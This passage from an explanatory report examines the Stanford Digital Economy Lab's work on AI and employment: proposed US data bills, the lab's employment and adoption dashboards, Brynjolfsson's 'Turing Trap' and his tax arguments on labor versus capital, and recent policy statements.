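- set up a research hub in the Labor Department, and let the department hire up to 20 technical experts outside the usual rules
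- test a new statistical series on how workers move between at least 15 occupations, which could draw on private payroll data
- invite AI developers and users to share anonymized data voluntarily, with a guarantee that regulators could not use it against them
- require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and to estimate its share of the job losses
- publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations over two, four and eight years

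The forecasts would normally be ranges from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the true figure should fall inside them about 60 percent of the time. After two years, anyone could test whether the forecasters had been too confident by checking whether roughly nine of 15 ranges contained the true figure. A single number for each occupation would not allow this test.

The bill's provision on payroll data resembles the lab's arrangement with ADP, and the National Academies committee had called for such partnerships. The resemblance does not show where the senators got the idea, and the bill's list of findings cites no research.

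The bill is weakest on what would have been the most expensive part of the economists' request. It would add questions to the household survey but authorizes no extra money for them. Its rule on layoffs would also not cover the reduced hiring that the payroll study describes.

#### The senators' letter

On March 5, 2026, nine senators, including Warner, Hawley and Banks, wrote to the Labor Secretary and the heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau. They complained that federal data on AI and work lagged significantly behind private data. The senators did not name the lab or any other research group, though they mentioned recent reporting about AI's effect on people entering the labor market.

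Their most specific request was for changes to the monthly survey of job openings, hires and separations, which does not record occupations. They wanted it to record the occupations and wages of workers who join or leave an employer, and to count hires, postings and layoffs directly related to AI. They also proposed following a new group of young Americans over many years. Data on hiring by occupation would bear directly on the payroll study's central claim, and neither the economists nor the two bills' sponsors had asked for it in that survey.

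| | Economists' letter | Clarity Act | PREPARE Act | Senators' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions in the household survey | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Larger household sample | Yes | No | No new money for surveys | No |
| Employers report AI layoffs | No | Every quarter | In mass-layoff notices | Through survey questions |
| Partnerships for private data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasts or scenarios | Scenarios | No | Both | No |

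#### What has changed so far

The PREPARE Act was still a proposal at the end of July 2026. *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Banks and Senator John Hickenlooper urged support for it at the hearing where Palagashvili testified, and lists three other co-sponsors from both parties. GovAI reviewed the Clarity Act and other proposals in the spring.

Congress has gone slightly further by encouraging the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations law, to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, including the jobs it destroys and creates. The statement sets no deadline and prescribes no method.

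The statistical agencies had begun some of this work before the nine senators wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had started to consider AI in its employment projections, and the Census Bureau had added questions about AI to two business surveys. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. Palagashvili told the subcommittee that the new wording, not a sudden rise in adoption, increased reported use from 10 to 17 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, puts the figure at about 18 percent by the end of 2025.

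Palagashvili asked for five additions to the PREPARE Act. The most valuable would link firms' answers about AI to federal records of whom they hire and what they pay. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, which the lab cannot do with ADP's anonymous clients. She also wanted:

- better data on occupations in the records that employers file
- a regular count of new businesses unlikely to hire anyone
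- survey questions about which of a worker's tasks AI has changed
- one annual report combining what the various federal agencies know

### The AI Economic Indicators

In June 2026 the lab began publishing some of the measurements that its director had asked the government to collect. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced three online dashboards, on employment, economic growth and AI adoption. The lab says the intended users include policymakers, businesses and workers, but this is not evidence that officials use the dashboards.

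#### The Canaries Dashboard

The Canaries Dashboard extends the payroll study with monthly data from ADP. At its launch it covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million people with known occupations in November 2022. Across all ages, employment since November 2022 had grown 1.1 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment had shrunk 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

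The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, as updated in October 2026, also reports figures for men and women separately. The table gives annual employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, in percent.

| | Women, since Nov. 2022 | Women, past year | Men, since Nov. 2022 | Men, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −4.5 | −5.4 | −2.5 | −3.1 |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3 | −3.6 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
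| Difference in points | 5.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has been falling faster over the past year, but so has employment of young women in the least exposed jobs, where AI is an unlikely cause. The employment gap between the most and least exposed jobs is therefore still widening, but more slowly than before, especially among women. The least exposed fifth of occupations had only 6.4 percent of the sample's workers in November 2022, so its recent figures may be erratic.

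The lab acknowledges that the dashboard, like the payroll study, shows only a correlation in an unrepresentative sample. The sample includes only firms with five years of continuous records, and that window moves forward every month, so a change from one release to the next may partly reflect a change in which firms qualify.

#### The Transformation Tracker

The lab uses its second dashboard, which it first called the Takeoff Tracker, to look for signs that AI is about to cause explosive economic growth. The dashboard tracks 12 national series, including productivity growth, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. The economist William Nordhaus proposed several of these series in 2021.

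For each series, the researchers estimate a trend up to 2019 and take its level in 2010. They then simulate how far the series might drift from that level by chance. They call the latest one-year average mild evidence of transformation if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, and strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reports that in July 2026, six series were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw nothing decisive in this, and they were right to be careful, because about a fifth of the 12 series, or two to three, should reach at least the mild category by chance alone. The two strong series, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue rises that began long before ChatGPT. The method compares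 them with their 2010 level, so it counts the continuation of an old trend as new evidence.

Productivity growth was neutral, with no break from recent levels. That fits poorly with Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase", although the update came before the strong third quarter.

#### The Adoption Monitor

The third dashboard collects other researchers' surveys of who uses AI. In the November 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62 percent of Americans used generative AI at work or at home in May. Nearly 90 percent of those users did so weekly, but only about a quarter did so daily.

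Two of the surveys show AI use at work rising toward 50 percent, while a third shows a decline. Executives in seven countries also answered questions about their firms between May and July 2026. American firms reported the highest use of AI, and firms in most of the countries expected their use of generative AI to fall over the next three years.

All of these figures are self-reported, and many respondents may not count AI built into software they already use. The dashboard shows the conflicting surveys side by side, but officials cannot use it to determine which one is right.

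## What has the lab argued about taxing automation and preparing workers?

Brynjolfsson mainly advises governments to stop taxing labor more heavily than capital (the machines, software and buildings that firms own), because the heavier tax on labor encourages firms to replace people. He also wants governments to support training.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI researchers have focused too much on imitating people, and that this focus threatens workers' pay and power.

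He argues that an employee who knows something the employer needs can bargain for higher pay and a say in decisions, because nobody can separate that knowledge from the employee and sell it. Once engineers put the knowledge into software, a company can own it, copy it and manage without the employee. But if AI lets employees do something new, the company still needs them, and they can insist on a share of the gains.

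Brynjolfsson argues in "The Turing Trap" that if a government taxed the owners of the machines and gave everyone else the money, people whose work nobody needs would have little power to stop the owners from ending the payments. The trap is being stuck in that position. He compares this to free trade, whose winners were supposed to compensate the losers and mostly did not.

He also thinks imitating humans is the less valuable goal. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and ancient medicine, but nothing like modern living standards. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

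The lab's customer-support study complicates this argument. The AI assistant complemented novices, but it did so by copying the best agents' methods into software that the company could use without those agents. Brynjolfsson says this is how workers lose their bargaining power.

### The case against the tax code

Brynjolfsson was making the tax argument before he founded the lab. In 2019 he asked Congress to tax capital and labor "at comparable rates", citing a report by an MIT group he belonged to. He also wanted to expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners, and to use carbon taxes to lower taxes on work.

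At the time, he presented this mainly as an issue of fairness between workers and owners. In *The Turing Trap*, he added that taxes influence the kind of AI that firms choose. He also went beyond equal treatment and suggested that the government could reasonably tax wages less than income from capital, because widely shared prosperity benefits everyone.

The top federal tax rates on wages and long-term investment gains were equal after the 1986 tax reform. By 2021 they were 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on gains. Investors can also put off the tax until they sell, and their heirs never pay it on gains made before they inherit.

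Brynjolfsson illustrates the problem with two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with 1,000 employees and one with none. He says the second pays far less in total taxes, but the difference is modest at ordinary salaries. If each employee costs $100,000 and taxes take 25 percent of that, the government collects $25 million on their pay. Corporate tax at 21 percent brings in $210 million from each company, so the second pays only about 11 percent less in total. The 1,000 people it doesn't employ might also work and pay taxes elsewhere.

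### A worker or a machine?

Effective tax rates, which take deductions into account, are better evidence. Brynjolfsson relies on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. They put the average tax on labor at 25 percent over the last few decades, according to Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*. They estimate that the rate on capital investment fell from 15 percent in the 1990s to about 5 percent, according to the Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers*.

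Suppose a worker and a machine can do the same job equally well. The worker wants $45,000 a year after tax. The machine loses $30,000 of its value each year through wear, and its owner wants a profit of $20,000 after tax. At a tax rate of t, they cost the firm:

worker: 45,000 / (1 − t)

machine: 30,000 + 20,000 / (1 − t)

The tax raises only part of the machine's cost because the owner can deduct the wear.

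| Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Worker costs | Machine costs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $45,000 | $50,000 | Worker |
| 25% | 15% (1990s) | $60,000 | $53,529 | Machine |
| 25% | 5% (recent) | $60,000 | $51,053 | Machine |
| 25% | 25% | $60,000 | $56,667 | Machine |
| 15% | 15% | $52,941 | $53,529 | Worker |

In this example, the worker is $5,000 cheaper than the machine without taxes. At recent tax rates the machine is about $8,900 cheaper, so the firm automates a job that a person could do at lower cost to society. The firm would still automate if the tax on capital rose to 25 percent. If labor and capital were taxed at the same rate, the worker would be cheaper only if that rate were below about 17 percent, so Brynjolfsson's proposal to lower taxes on work matters as much as his call for comparable rates.

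Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best possible one would raise employment across the whole economy by about 4 percent. That figure comes from a model, and no country has tested it.

### Equal rates or a robot tax?

Equalizing rates means changing the general taxes on wages and investment, whereas a robot or AI tax would apply only to particular technologies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on one such proposal. The bill would tax tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and spend the money on jobs if AI caused mass unemployment.

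Brynjolfsson supports equalizing rates but did not propose a robot tax in the testimony or the essay. In a note to the essay, he prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about specific technologies because it can be hard to tell whether a machine complements workers or replaces them. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, would add a special tax on automation if Congress could not adopt the best general rates.

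### Objections

The main objection is that taxing investment makes everyone poorer, including workers. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes on investment, argues that cashiers replaced by self-checkout machines can do other productive work. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues more broadly in *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) that automation lowers prices or raises wages, and that the extra spending creates jobs, including entry-level ones. A classic result in economics, by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, also favors taxing capital less than labor. Taxes on capital discourage investment in the machines that make workers productive, which lowers wages too.

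Brynjolfsson acknowledges that he is reversing this result, but argues that an employer who replaces a worker ignores the harm to the worker's family and town, including crime and addiction. Acemoglu and colleagues add that much recent automation destroys jobs while barely improving efficiency, so discouraging it would do little economic harm. That argument applies to self-checkout machines, but Brynjolfsson can't use it for AI because he expects AI to raise productivity a great deal.

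Automation is also hard to define. Equal rates avoid the need for a definition, but a higher tax on all capital makes helpful tools more expensive too. Brynjolfsson's example is the bulldozer, which makes its driver's work worth far more than that of someone with a shovel. Cutting taxes on wages is better aimed, since it benefits a firm that buys a bulldozer and hires a driver.

Finally, if one country raises taxes on capital, companies can build their factories and data centers in another. Brynjolfsson does not address this problem in the essay, but parts of his program are less vulnerable to it. A country can lower taxes on wages without an international agreement, although it must replace the revenue. A tax on inherited investment gains would also apply to American heirs wherever the investments are.

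### Taxes in a fully automated economy

Other researchers at the lab have considered what happens if machines eventually do all the work. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, lab fellows Benzell and Ye (2024) modeled automation at ten or more times its current pace, along with possible policy responses. They warn that labor's share of national income could fall sharply.

In December 2025, Philip Trammell, then a postdoctoral economist at the lab, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more specific tax proposal in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the fact that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulate machines, each extra one earns them less, while wages rise because workers have more equipment. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines no longer need workers, these limits on owners' share of income disappear, and the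 share rises from its historical 20 to 40 percent toward 100 percent.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. They expect even greater inequality, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

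Brynjolfsson wants to use taxes to keep workers necessary, while Trammell and Patel want to use them to redistribute wealth after automation has made workers unnecessary. *The Turing Trap* gives a reason to doubt the second plan, because people without bargaining power might be unable to keep such a tax in force. Trammell and Patel do not predict when full automation will arrive.

### Training and first jobs

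In 2019 Brynjolfsson told Congress to build education around skills that machines lack. That advice is harder to follow now that AI has acquired some of those skills sooner than he expected. His later argument about who should pay for training does not depend on predicting what AI will be able to do.

Brynjolfsson writes in *The Turing Trap* that for every dollar companies spend on machine learning, they may need to spend nine on skills and other intangible investments. Yet a company that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor, and many workers cannot afford to train themselves. He therefore wants governments to provide training or subsidize it, though he doesn't say how large the subsidy should be or which programs work.

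Brynjolfsson sees a related danger in the decline in entry-level hiring. In an August 2026 interview with The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he warned that companies that stop hiring beginners will lack experienced staff later. The warning alone is unlikely to change much, because each company may still hope to recruit people trained elsewhere. He also described a company that uses AI to train young employees faster, an approach the customer-support study suggests can work.

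Other economists have made more concrete proposals. According to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution suggests paying employers to hire younger workers and providing wage insurance, which typically covers part of the lost pay when people who lose their jobs take lower-paid ones. Labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards would overhaul unemployment insurance and help people move for work.

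### Current plans in Washington

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) sets out four kinds of policy on AI and work: brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Steering AI toward helping workers is the central idea of *The Turing Trap*, but Acemoglu and others have also long promoted it, so the overlap is weak evidence of the lab's influence. Another Brookings paper, *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026), predicts that AI's effects will be uneven and recommends targeted measures that governments can adjust.

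The Economy of the Future Commission Act addresses tax reform more directly. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced it on March 11, 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers*, 2026), and a companion bill followed in the House in April. The act would create a commission of policymakers and experts from across industries. The commission would have seven months to report on AI's likely effects on jobs and the economy, and 13 months to recommend laws on retraining, taxes and unemployment insurance (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, 2026).

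The commission's first report would also estimate federal revenue five and ten years ahead and discuss whether AI is likely to raise or lower it, according to a summary of the *Economy of the Future Commission Act* from Senator Mark Warner's office. Brynjolfsson has made a related point, that companies without employees pay no payroll tax. He also has access to both of the bill's sponsors, Warner and Rounds, because he serves on the task force they co-chair. Neither fact shows that the tax provision came from him. The commission could only make recommendations.

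There is no sign that any government has changed its taxes on the lab's advice. In July 2025 Congress moved in the opposite direction by permanently allowing businesses to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* describes reducing such deductions as a main remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues considered. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint that Congress has not passed one significant law to address AI's impacts.

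### "We Must Act Now"

In a statement on July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Brynjolfsson organized the statement with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluator METR, and Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at Anthropic. Korinek had interviewed Brynjolfsson about *The Turing Trap* at a Brookings event (2022).

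The statement is only a few sentences long. The signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call for research and for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people, but propose no tax, training program or law.

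The list of signatories attracted more attention than the text. It included executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates who had been prominent AI skeptics. The New York Times saw this as a sign that economists increasingly agree about the risk of disruption. Platformer called the text fairly anodyne and noted that it made no specific request. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the total number of jobs. Eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

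Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, described the statement as a demand for better information rather than a policy platform. Brynjolfsson also told The New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, did not sign the statement and had pointed out a week earlier that five common measures of AI exposure disagree most about the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. More data will be less useful if researchers can't agree on which jobs to track.

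### The warning and the forecast

Five weeks after the statement, Brynjolfsson told The Washington Post that he saw no sign of economy-wide job destruction. He expects AI to be enormously more capable by 2030, but unemployment to be "somewhere in its historical range". Slashdot wrote in its headline that he "now believes" this, though he had told Congress in 2019 that mass unemployment was not coming soon.

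The two positions are compatible. The signatories described what could happen within ten years, while Brynjolfsson said what he thought was most likely within four. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of mass job loss can expect it not to happen and still want the government to prepare for it. Displacement also differs from unemployment, since people who lose their jobs may find others.

The forecast is hard to test, however. American unemployment has ranged from 2.5 percent in 1953 to almost 15 percent in April 2020, so even in a severe recession it would stay within that range. Brynjolfsson also called what is coming a "tsunami" in both July and August, which fits poorly with an unremarkable unemployment rate.

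*The Turing Trap* offers one way to reconcile them, because workers can keep their jobs and still lose pay and bargaining power. If that is the danger Brynjolfsson has in mind, wages and labor's share of income would fall before unemployment rose.
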